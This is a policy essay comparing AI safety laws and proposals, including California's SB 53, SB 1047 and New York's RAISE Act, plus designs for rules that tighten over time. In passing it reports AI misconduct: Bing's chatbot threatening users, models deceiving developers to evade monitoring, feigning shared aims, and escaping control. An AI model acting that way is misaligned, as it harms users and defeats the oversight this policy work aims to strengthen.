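A disclosure law could also do harm by displacing a better law. In the summer of 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Amodei wrote a *New York Times* op-ed opposing it and calling for federal transparency rules. Brennan, Kak and Myers West, leaders of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry's power, welcomed his opposition but distrusted his alternative. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025), they warned of a federal law that would require basic disclosures and preempt stricter state rules. On that view, such a law would be as bad as having none, because it would remove the stricter rules and make the industry look regulated.

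The critics cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls grew to ban the technology in policing and other sensitive areas, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting it. Washington State then passed a law with Microsoft's backing. According to Brennan and colleagues, it provided for optional audits and consultation, whereas many advocates had wanted a ban on police use. They also point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulation was essential and lobbied against SB 1047 fifteen months later.

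Washington's law is an imperfect comparison because no federal statute overrode anything there. Instead, a mild bill passed where a stricter one might have. Much the same then happened in New York. Legislators had passed a version of the RAISE bill that prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the entire text with a near copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors negotiated some improvements, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and a requirement that developers describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks rather than how they "approach" them. The final version no longer prohibited developers from releasing unsafe models.

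So California's disclosure law did help displace a stronger law, without any involvement from Congress. It is less clear what would have happened without SB 53. Hochul might have accepted more of the original bill, or she might have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, leaving New York with nothing. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, argued that the negotiated additions showed SB 53 to be "merely a first step" and not a ceiling. Illinois legislators started from similar material and added compulsory audits, which supports his reading.

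Anthropic later conceded most of what AI Now asked for on preemption. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic says Congress should leave state law alone unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes. Even then, preemption would cover only the functions that Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and complying with federal rules would not shield a company from liability under state law. But Congress could adopt the disclosure duties without Anthropic's other proposals, add broad preemption, and still point out that a leading developer had recommended those duties.

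AI Now also disagreed with Anthropic about more than preemption. Brennan and colleagues agreed with Amodei that the industry needs transparency requirements, but wanted them to cover the whole supply chain and the use of AI in schools, workplaces and hospitals. They also wanted testing before deployment, bans on the worst uses, limits on data collection, and tougher antitrust enforcement. Uncertainty about how to stop an AI-assisted biological attack has very little bearing on most of these measures.

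### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Industries have previously asked governments to wait for better science, and Casper and colleagues think the AI debate is repeating the pattern. They present three statements that are hard to tell apart with the subject blanked out, and invite readers to guess the source of each. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047.

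The history behind the quiz comes largely from *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted slanted research and told the press that the evidence was too thin to act on. Regulation came long after it was needed. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s and helped run its campaign of doubt, later broke with the company. He concluded that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

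This is suggestive evidence about AI at best. People with good reasons for caution use much the same words as people with bad ones, so the resemblance tells us little about who is right. The cases are also ones where the harm proved real. To judge how much suspicion a call for more evidence deserves, we would also need to count the times an industry made that call and the feared harm never came. Casper and colleagues do offer more direct evidence about motive. The 2024 proposal for evidence-based policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to AI or technology companies that the article didn't list. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't identify those affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

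The tobacco comparison fits Anthropic worse than it fits the Lofgren letter. Tobacco companies disputed that their product caused harm, while Anthropic itself warned of harm from AI. Anthropic also said it did not know which safeguards would prevent that harm, whereas the remedy for the harm from cigarettes was always fairly clear.

The tobacco case does carry over in that companies hold the evidence. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, and that the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote standard legal advice to engineers not to put safety worries in emails, because opposing lawyers may find them. If writing down dangers hurts companies, the evidence that everyone says they are waiting for will be slow to arrive. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* drew a similar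 lesson from tobacco. In a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quote, the report says that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort public understanding, and that independent verification is necessary. That is a serious criticism of a law under which companies certify their own compliance, as they would have under Anthropic's 2025 outline.

Casper and colleagues propose a remedy closer to Anthropic's than their history might suggest. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They concede that limited science can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to hurry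 with process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, nine of which are duties to document something, from internal risk assessments to shutdown procedures. By a rough count, SB 53 has since enacted about half the list.

The proposals differ in their measures to keep developers honest. Casper and colleagues want independent outsiders to assess the risks of frontier systems, and courts to be able to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. SB 1047 contained versions of both measures, and Anthropic's 2025 outline contained neither. On this account, regulation should start with disclosure, provided that someone other than the developer can test what it discloses and penalize poor performance.

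### Reasonable care as the missing option

Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE bill was mainly a government checklist, though arguments for transparency mandates often present the alternative that way. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, required a developer's own framework to specify protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care, and to be clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The version of RAISE in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but did not specify those safeguards.

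Salib makes the legal argument that open-ended standards have an advantage over specific rules when nobody yet knows the best precautions. Salib wrote that under both bills, companies would have decided which of thousands of possible measures did the least damage to innovation. If that is right, the immaturity of the science favors a standard of care, and refuting prescriptive rules is not enough to justify settling for disclosure.

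The charge of a false choice is fairer against Anthropic's position in 2025, when its proposal no longer included a duty of care, than against its position in 2024. In July 2024 Anthropic described safety frameworks as public records of what companies believe reasonable care to be, and in August it listed the clarified standard of care among SB 1047's main benefits. It accepted the duty then but objected to most enforcement of it before a catastrophe.

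The table compares the four texts, using the bills themselves and Gluck's comparison of the two enacted laws.

| | SB 1047 as passed (2024, vetoed) | RAISE as first passed (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty beyond disclosure | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Appropriate safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Follow own framework | Follow own framework |
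| Who chooses the safeguards | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Maximum penalty on a developer | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State agency's part | Guidance, rules for auditors, updated thresholds | No power to write rules | Recommends new definitions | Can write rules |

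Anthropic's reply is that a vague duty becomes specific once the state can enforce it before any harm occurs. Someone has to define reasonable testing, and whoever does that is writing the rules. In July 2024 Anthropic argued that this kind of enforcement needed a new agency and new powers "to define and enforce compliance standards". That summer's bill supports the point. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, its Frontier Model Division would have issued standards and best practices "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" and also advised the Attorney General on possible violations. A company might in theory have been free to ignore the division's guidance, but its lawyers would surely have told it not to, because the division also advised the official who could sue.

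This reply is weaker against later bill texts. After legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, Anthropic judged that the remaining guidance and audits would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm. The original RAISE bill gave no agency the power to write rules, so New York's attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a particular company's safeguards were inappropriate. Prosecutors can in effect make rules through lawsuits and settlements, but the bill covered so few companies that there would have been few cases, and a judge could have rejected a bad legal theory.

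Liability after a catastrophe would also produce rules. Other developers would learn from the first judgment what reasonable care had required, and would presumably adopt it. Anthropic's preferred scheme therefore delays the rules until people have died, in exchange for the benefit of hindsight. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on whether the threat of a lawsuit restrains anyone beforehand. Another commenter on the LessWrong post illustrated the difficulty with a developer worth $5 billion. Liability gives it the right incentive to prevent a disaster that costs $1 billion, which it can pay for, but not one that costs $400 billion, which it can't. The only way to make it take the larger risk seriously is to penalize unsafe practice itself, as regulators do with nuclear plants that have never had an accident.

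The objection that prevailed in New York was nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. Hochul complained that the RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators are thus told that the science is too young if they name the safeguards and that the law is too vague if they don't. Salib had warned that such complaints would count against any law. That is mostly right, but the two objections are hard to satisfy together, because the usual remedy for a vague duty is official guidance, which Anthropic feared would harden into rules.

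New York's amended act resolved the tension oddly. It dropped the duty but still gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, mostly about what companies must disclose. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the act when Hochul signed it. They may mainly have been glad that two large states now had similar laws. Still, by then Anthropic was evidently willing to accept an agency that wrote rules for frontier developers, as long as the law didn't also require their safeguards to be good enough.

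Its 2026 framework does raise that question. Among the possible remedies, Anthropic suggests fines for deploying models with "inadequately mitigated risks", which is close to a standard of care enforced before harm occurs. To guard against overreach, it gives legislators the option of barring the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. The agency could then act only after the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

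## The objection that young science tells against disclosure duties too

Anthropic treated disclosure as the one duty that lawmakers could safely impose while the science was young. Some scholars and trade groups doubt this, arguing that a company's published measurements may be worth little if nobody can reliably measure the dangers of frontier AI. Few of them oppose all disclosure. Most want a narrower duty, a confidential one, or a delay until companies have something reliable to report.

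### Publishing a test that may not measure the danger

Suppose a law requires a developer to publish the result of a trial in which novices did no better with its model than with the internet. If the trial was badly designed, publishing the result doesn't make it better evidence.

The California Chamber of Commerce reported that academics who opposed SB 1047 complained of the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment" (CalChamber, 2024). That bill included a duty of care, but the complaint applies equally to the assessments that SB 53 requires developers to summarize.

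*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) works out the objection in detail. Its eleven authors, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, asked whether companies could technically comply with four kinds of regulation and whether agencies could enforce them: disclosure, registration of models with the government, licensing and auditing. Young science causes trouble for all four, though disclosure seems to avoid the problem because an agency can demand whatever is "relevant" or "material" without knowing much about AI. Registration needs criteria that track risk, licensing needs standards for judging a model regardless of its use, and auditing needs a uniform standard to audit against.

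They concluded that it avoids only part of the problem, because a law can demand information that nobody can collect. Federal guidelines, for example, ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts or risks. The authors doubted that developers could predict which impacts were likely or how serious they would be, and warned that disclosure rules that rely heavily on prediction will get unreliable answers. SB 53 asks for facts, such as which tests a company ran, but also for an assessment of catastrophic risk, which is partly a forecast. The regular risk reports that Anthropic proposed in 2026 would depend on forecasts even more.

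This weakens Anthropic's premise that the state can punish lying without knowing what is safe. An official can prove that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run, but it is much harder to prove that "we judge the risk to be low" is false when experts have no agreed way to measure the risk. Guha and colleagues point out that securities law protects companies whose forward-looking statements turn out to be wrong. SB 53 similarly exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and this exception will cover more statements the less anyone knows about the risks.

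Defenders of disclosure can reply that publishing a weak test exposes its weakness. Outside experts can object to a trial that had twelve participants and lasted an afternoon, but only if the company publishes it. Guha and colleagues themselves think test results are more useful to publish than details of how a company built its system. Meta's Galactica model, for example, produced false science even though Meta had trained it on carefully selected scientific papers.

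But the reply only works if the company publishes its methods, because a one-sentence statement that tests found no significant danger doesn't show whether the tests were weak. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and how much access outside testers had received. A developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would also have had to describe the limitations of its assessments. The enacted law requires only summaries and omits the provisions best suited to exposing a weak test.

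### Who can use the information

According to the research that Guha and colleagues review, disclosure works best when readers can understand it and act on it, and when somebody can verify it. Company accounts meet these conditions fairly well. Analysts translate the accounts into share prices, investors can sell, and shareholders can sue over false statements.

Safety frameworks do much worse, especially on the second condition. Someone who reads that a chatbot might help a terrorist can switch to another chatbot, but switching doesn't protect them from the terrorist. The readers who can do something useful are mostly officials and legislators.

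Disclosures are also hard to verify. Casper and colleagues offered the nutrition label as a model of process regulation, but Guha and colleagues cite it as a warning. The Food and Drug Administration had stopped sampling food products at random, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Chemists at least knew how to test food against its label, whereas there is no settled method for checking many of the claims made about catastrophic risk.

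Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, would send the information to officials instead of the public. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that requiring formal safety tests before release would be effective, because the risks are too broad, a model's uses are too flexible and the technology moves too fast. He would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, red-team findings, safety evaluations and incidents, and to make them available in confidence to a designated government body.

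The public would see less under this approach than under Anthropic's 2025 outline, but officials would have more power. Koonin sees merit in supervision modeled on bank examination, including the power to require mitigations before a problem becomes a public crisis. Anthropic's outline gave officials no such power. Koonin thinks that governance will not get easier "until the underlying science does", but he still wants oversight, along with public funding for research into how models work.

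Confidentiality would let companies describe a vulnerability frankly without telling attackers about it. But independent researchers couldn't criticize a poor test, so oversight would depend almost entirely on the examiners' skill. The government may struggle to find good examiners. In a policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha and colleagues reported that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs were choosing government jobs.

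### Habits that harden into rules

A disclosure law can also turn one company's practices into everyone's. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reproduced, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic meant this as praise, since rivals could no longer gain an advantage by doing less. But anyone who believes the science is immature should worry about formalizing what companies happened to be doing in 2025.

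SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds, which may be tiered, and the safeguards they apply based on testing against them. Anthropic's RSP has much the same structure, and Amodei's complaint about wasted effort under the RSP makes it an awkward model for an industry. If danger builds up gradually, or comes from many models working together, thresholds for single models may be a poor way to manage it, but large developers will still have to describe them. They must also describe how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which encourages companies to converge.

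Koonin has a similar concern even about the confidential records he favors. He writes in a footnote that documentation requirements that sound straightforward in legislation can become "compliance theater" in practice.

The danger is smaller than with a prescriptive rule, because SB 53 specifies which topics developers must address but not what they must say about them. A developer could presumably write that thresholds are a poor guide and explain what it does instead, but its lawyers may prefer to copy a framework that the Attorney General has not challenged.

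### Costs now and benefits later

After SB 1047 failed, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that laws aimed at future risks impose burdens at once, through reporting duties, paperwork and the impression of yet another regulation, while improving hardly anyone's life in the near term. He thought the evidence for the risks was strong, but he worried that early laws would unite their opponents, and that warnings which didn't come true on schedule would discredit better warnings later. He would have put more effort into government institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which could build expertise and credibility first. He conceded that his argument is less persuasive if dangerous capabilities might arrive suddenly, without smaller disasters as warnings.

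Leicht was writing about binding regulation in general, and a disclosure law for frontier developers costs less than most. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten such firms in the United States, which spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their most advanced systems. The salaries of the people who write safety reports are small by comparison. Like Casper and colleagues, Ball and Ramakrishnan treat uncertainty as a reason to start collecting evidence, and they call reducing it one of the chief tasks of frontier AI regulation, perhaps the chief task for now.

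Besides costing money, disclosure duties can slow down model updates, which often fix important faults. Guha and colleagues note that this will happen if every release requires a lot of manual paperwork. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. Guha and colleagues also expect disclosure duties to favor large incumbents, which can afford compliance staff. SB 53 mostly avoids that by requiring little of smaller frontier developers, which must publish basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents.

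That exemption drew the opposite complaint. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They wanted the law to cover models according to their risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators can't yet measure that risk well enough to decide which models a law covers. They don't trust computing power as a substitute either. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, but almost certainly used too little computing power in training for SB 1047 to cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest looking at the company instead, for example at its yearly spending on AI research. A small firm with a dangerous model would still be exempt, but the government could tell which firms had to report.

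### Relying on existing law

Lawmakers might not need to require AI disclosure if other laws already covered the harms. In their 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues suggested that tighter regulation of the laboratories needed to produce a biological weapon might address some catastrophic risks more easily than rules for AI models. They also found that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those MIT students had obtained from chatbots in an exercise on causing a pandemic. That comparison is weak evidence about 2026 models, which are far more capable.

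Laboratory rules are worth having whatever happens to AI law, but they don't help against cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even for biology, Koonin expects AI to weaken one of the main checks. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but AI may help people design new sequences that aren't on any list.

The trade groups made the same argument about whistleblowers, saying that California law already protected them. They also applied the immature-science argument to disclosure by employees, saying that people in research and development may disagree significantly about which actions create a risk, so an employee's claim of danger would be subjective. But the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had already noted, in a passage that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes, that many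 existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law.

### The White House and Utah

Some opponents rejected disclosure laws outright. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed SB 53, and in February 2026 the Trump administration opposed a similar Utah bill, HB 286. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion piece defending the bill, HB 286 covered transparency, safety planning, incident reports and whistleblowers, and created no new agency. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing the bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, to abandon it.

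In its one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported that Fiefia said nobody explained what this meant, and that the bill never reached a vote. The bill's sponsor in the Utah Senate told KUER (2026), a public radio station, that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't say what they were.

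In a December 2025 executive order, the administration objected to "excessive State regulation". That objection isn't about science, and it could apply to good and bad disclosure rules alike. The administration doesn't seem to oppose all sharing of safety information, since according to Koonin it set up a voluntary program in June 2026 under which developers share models with federal evaluators.

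### Reporting what has already happened

Incident reporting depends less on the science of risk than any other disclosure duty. A company doesn't need a validated test to report that its model helped someone attack a hospital. Guha and colleagues made incident reporting their first recommendation despite their doubts about disclosure. In their 2023 brief, they proposed both mandatory and voluntary reports, modeled on the systems for reporting drug side effects and cyberattacks, and judged that such a scheme would need relatively few technical resources.

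Incident reporting still requires someone to define an incident. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which brings back the judgment that incident reporting was supposed to avoid. The broader July 2025 draft would have covered any unauthorized access to model weights. As the law stands, a model's break-in to an outside database might well not count if it hurt no one.

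Catastrophes are rare, so officials would learn most from near misses. SB 53 largely leaves these out, which is a serious limitation. The trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law lets it amend its report later.

### Reassurance without information

Skeptics of disclosure and critics who want stronger laws both fear that published tests will reassure people without informing them. Guha and colleagues warn that incomplete disclosures can give false assurance. In their example, US Customs and Border Protection initially left its heavily used face-scanning system off a public list of the government's AI systems, so readers of the list would have had no reason to suspect that the system existed. AI Now's leaders feared that basic disclosure rules could also give false assurance.

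Disclosure may also change how the discloser behaves. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers who revealed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it. A company publishing a risk report is in a different position from an adviser facing a client, so these experiments are only weak evidence about AI developers.

The critics respond by asking for independent testing and a minimum standard, while Koonin would move disclosure out of public view. Guha and colleagues are closer to the critics, because they recommend outside audits under government oversight as well as incident reports. One of Guha's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later helped lead the group behind the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. That report repeats the central doubt about disclosure, that its value "is naturally limited by the information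 these developers have", in a passage that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes. The report still recommends transparency, together with assessment by outsiders who might find what the developers missed.

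## Proposals for requirements that tighten as knowledge grows

A legislature that distrusts today's tests can pass a law now that sets out how its requirements will get stricter, instead of writing one of those tests into law or letting developers pick their own forever. Researchers and legislators have proposed at least five ways to do this. The proposals differ in who tightens the rules, what prompts the change, and what happens if nobody acts. This last difference matters because legislatures and agencies are often busy, divided or under pressure to leave things alone.

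### The California Report and early choices

Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the work and published the final version in June 2025, without taking a position on any bill. They agreed with Anthropic that the science is immature, citing in particular the lack of rigorous methods for evaluating AI. But they concluded that policymakers should draw on a wider range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and the history of earlier technologies, and adopt policies that produce more evidence.

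Under the motto "trust but verify", the report proposes that developers publish information about their systems, because they know them best, and that other people check that information. Policymakers would write clear standards for what developers publish. The report also recommends outside evaluations, legal protection for the researchers who carry them out, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. SB 53 adopted the publishing, whistleblowing and reporting parts but left outside evaluation optional.

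The report also claims that early choices about a technology and its regulation can create "enduring path dependencies", with the early internet as its main example. An early choice persists because people build on it, which makes the alternatives harder to adopt every year. Like the Collingridge dilemma, path dependence is as much a reason to act early as to wait.

The report's advice on thresholds is more useful. It says a law should include a way to change its thresholds and to replace the measure they are based on. A law that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used in training may eventually need a different measure, not just a higher number. If early choices do persist, then how a law gets updated is one of the most important things for a legislature to settle at the start.

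### A test that arrives in 2028

One duty and one hypothetical discovery are enough to compare the designs. The duty comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires a large developer's framework to describe in detail how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but doesn't specify a test. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

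Suppose a developer gives its models a written virology exam and treats any score below a graduate student's as safe. In March 2028, researchers publish a better test, in which a model coaches volunteers through harmless laboratory procedures that resemble the hard steps in making a weapon. They have validated it by showing that different laboratories get similar results for the same model and that the scores predict how much help novices get in longer, supervised trials. Outside researchers then run the test on the developer's newest model, which counted as safe under the written exam, and get an alarming result.

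### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad duties, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules only where practices are mature enough. Regulators and outside experts would closely supervise how each developer met the duties, while the government urgently built up its own expertise. As knowledge grew, the regulator would replace principles with rules. Some requirements could become specific sooner than others. A rule about protecting model weights could presumably come before one about biological tests, because computer security is the older field.

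The proposal by Schuett and colleagues rests on seven assumptions. Anthropic's 2024 letters contain versions of five of them: the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve those practices, developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and regulators have limited expertise. The other two are that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

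The design depends mainly on the assumption that regulators can judge whether safety measures are adequate even if they can't devise them, as a building inspector can recognize a dangerous staircase without being able to design a good one. If that is true, the immaturity of the science is a reason to give AI regulators supervisory powers, and Anthropic's 2025 outline was wrong to leave those out. If regulators can't judge adequacy either, the design fails. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable for anyone who rejects their assumptions, whereas Anthropic used doubts about officials' competence to argue for less official involvement of any kind.

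When the 2028 test appears, the supervisor can immediately ask the developer why it still relies on a quiz. This takes no new law, because the developer already has a duty to assess the danger adequately, and the new test changes what counts as adequate. After watching several companies use the test for a year or so, the regulator can write it into a rule. The default is also good, because if the regulator never writes the rule, the general duty still applies, and a developer that ignores a well-known better test is in a weak position.

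The main objection is that everything depends on the supervisors until the rule is written. They initially know less than the companies they supervise and will learn much of what they know from them. This raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often without any corruption. A captured supervisor could keep accepting the quiz every year. In their summary, Schuett and colleagues write that the approach should likely become more rule-based "over time", which leaves the timing to the regulator's judgment.

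### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky set out a more automatic approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under these commitments, if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary until they are. Karnofsky thought that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet pose catastrophic risks, but that this could change quickly and unpredictably. The commitments were meant to prepare for that without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

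These commitments handle uncertainty about the risks well. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon can readily sign one, because they expect its condition never to be met. The commitments handle uncertainty about safeguards much less well, because the drafter has to name the safeguard years before anyone needs it, or describe it so loosely that it leaves most of the requirement undecided.

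If a legislature writes the commitment into law, it decides on all the tightening when it passes the bill. A test result then triggers the safeguards, so officials don't need the political courage to impose them later. The default is therefore strict, provided someone runs the test and reports the result honestly. In a voluntary framework, the company sets the condition and can change it.

Suppose New York's act had required developers to add strong filters and secure a model's weights if the model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. In 2028 the quiz indicates no such help, but the new test indicates a lot. If the act requires developers to use the best validated measure, the safeguards become compulsory as soon as the test result comes in. If it names the quiz, or lets the developer choose the measure, the developer need not add them. Whether the safeguards are required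 therefore depends on a phrase about measurement that legislators would have had to get right two years before the test existed.

Drafters also have no agreed list of triggers to copy, though Karnofsky (2024) sketched some candidate capabilities. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argued that the field should release risk management early and improve it through use, as AI companies do with their products. This is good advice for a company, which can replace a bad threshold within weeks, but a legislature may need years to replace one it has written into statute.

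Even a clear trigger may not prompt action when it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment people might have written in 2020. One of its triggers for a pause is an AI that appears to behave deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post says that AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and concludes that companies should pause. The commitment was hypothetical, so nobody broke it, and an author choosing triggers with hindsight can easily pick ones that models have already met. Still, people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them. The post also concedes that nobody knows which mitigations would be appropriate, which leaves the "then" half of the commitment unspecified. Anthropic's RSP began as a set of if-then commitments, which the company abandoned in the third version.

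### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private bodies do most of the regulating. In their model, set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each developer buys regulation from one of them. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalizes violations, and the government checks that the regulator is achieving the required outcomes.

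The regulators compete for clients, but the government holds them all to the same goals. This is meant to keep them from competing on how well they protect the public, and it gives them a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive ways of meeting those goals, possibly by using AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to frontier developers. It proposes private bodies that would develop standards, evaluations and audits to hold companies to an "elevated standard of care". Competition among these bodies would help society discover new ways of governing.

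This design could respond to the 2028 test faster than any other, because a private regulator could require the test within weeks, without a vote or a public comment period. But its client would then have to delay a valuable model. If a rival regulator still accepts the quiz, the developer can switch to it unless the government notices. If the government does nothing, the private regulators may get more efficient but have little reason to get stricter.

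The new test would help the government even more than it helped the regulators. Officials could measure whether a regulator's clients were releasing models that help novices, and revoke the license of a regulator whose clients did badly. They could not have done this before 2028. They also can't judge regulators by counting catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare and waiting for the first one could be too late. So regulatory markets let the government avoid choosing safeguards, but it still has to measure results, which also requires a mature science. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk from frontier models may well be one of the exceptions, at least for now.

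Capture is also a more serious danger here than in most inspection markets. There are so few frontier developers that a private regulator might have only two or three clients and could not easily risk angering any of them. *Regulatory Markets* mentions that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, came out in favor of a regulatory market in AI testing companies. His support suggests that some people in the industry expect to be comfortable with such regulators, though it doesn't discredit the idea.

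Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government must approve any private assurers and always keep the authority to act when they fail. Hadfield and Clark's model already includes licensing and oversight, so the two positions are closer than they look. But to tell when a private regulator is failing, the government needs much of the expertise that the model was meant to save it from acquiring.

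### An agency that can update the rules

A more familiar solution is to keep the statute general and let an agency fill in the details and revise them. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that governments can prepare to regulate before deciding how much to regulate, by building capable institutions, giving them flexible powers and making sure they receive information from companies. Its main reason is that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may have no time left to prepare. It would also let agencies update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

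According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 feared that its computing threshold would go out of date. The same can happen to any definition fixed in a statute. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* now calls for institutions that can update standards as new evidence emerges.

Power over definitions only lets the agency change which companies the law covers. To turn the 2028 test into a requirement, the agency would also need power over the minimum contents of every framework. It could then propose a rule requiring every framework to use a biological test that meets certain criteria. After taking public comments and answering them, it would issue a final version. This process often takes a year or more, so a rule proposed in mid-2028 might take effect in late 2029, or later if a company sued. A rule that set criteria instead of naming a specific test would last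 longer and leave room for better tests.

If the agency does nothing, the old list stays in force and the developer keeps using its quiz. A legislature can make inaction less likely by setting deadlines for the agency, or by letting outsiders petition for a rule and sue if they get no answer.

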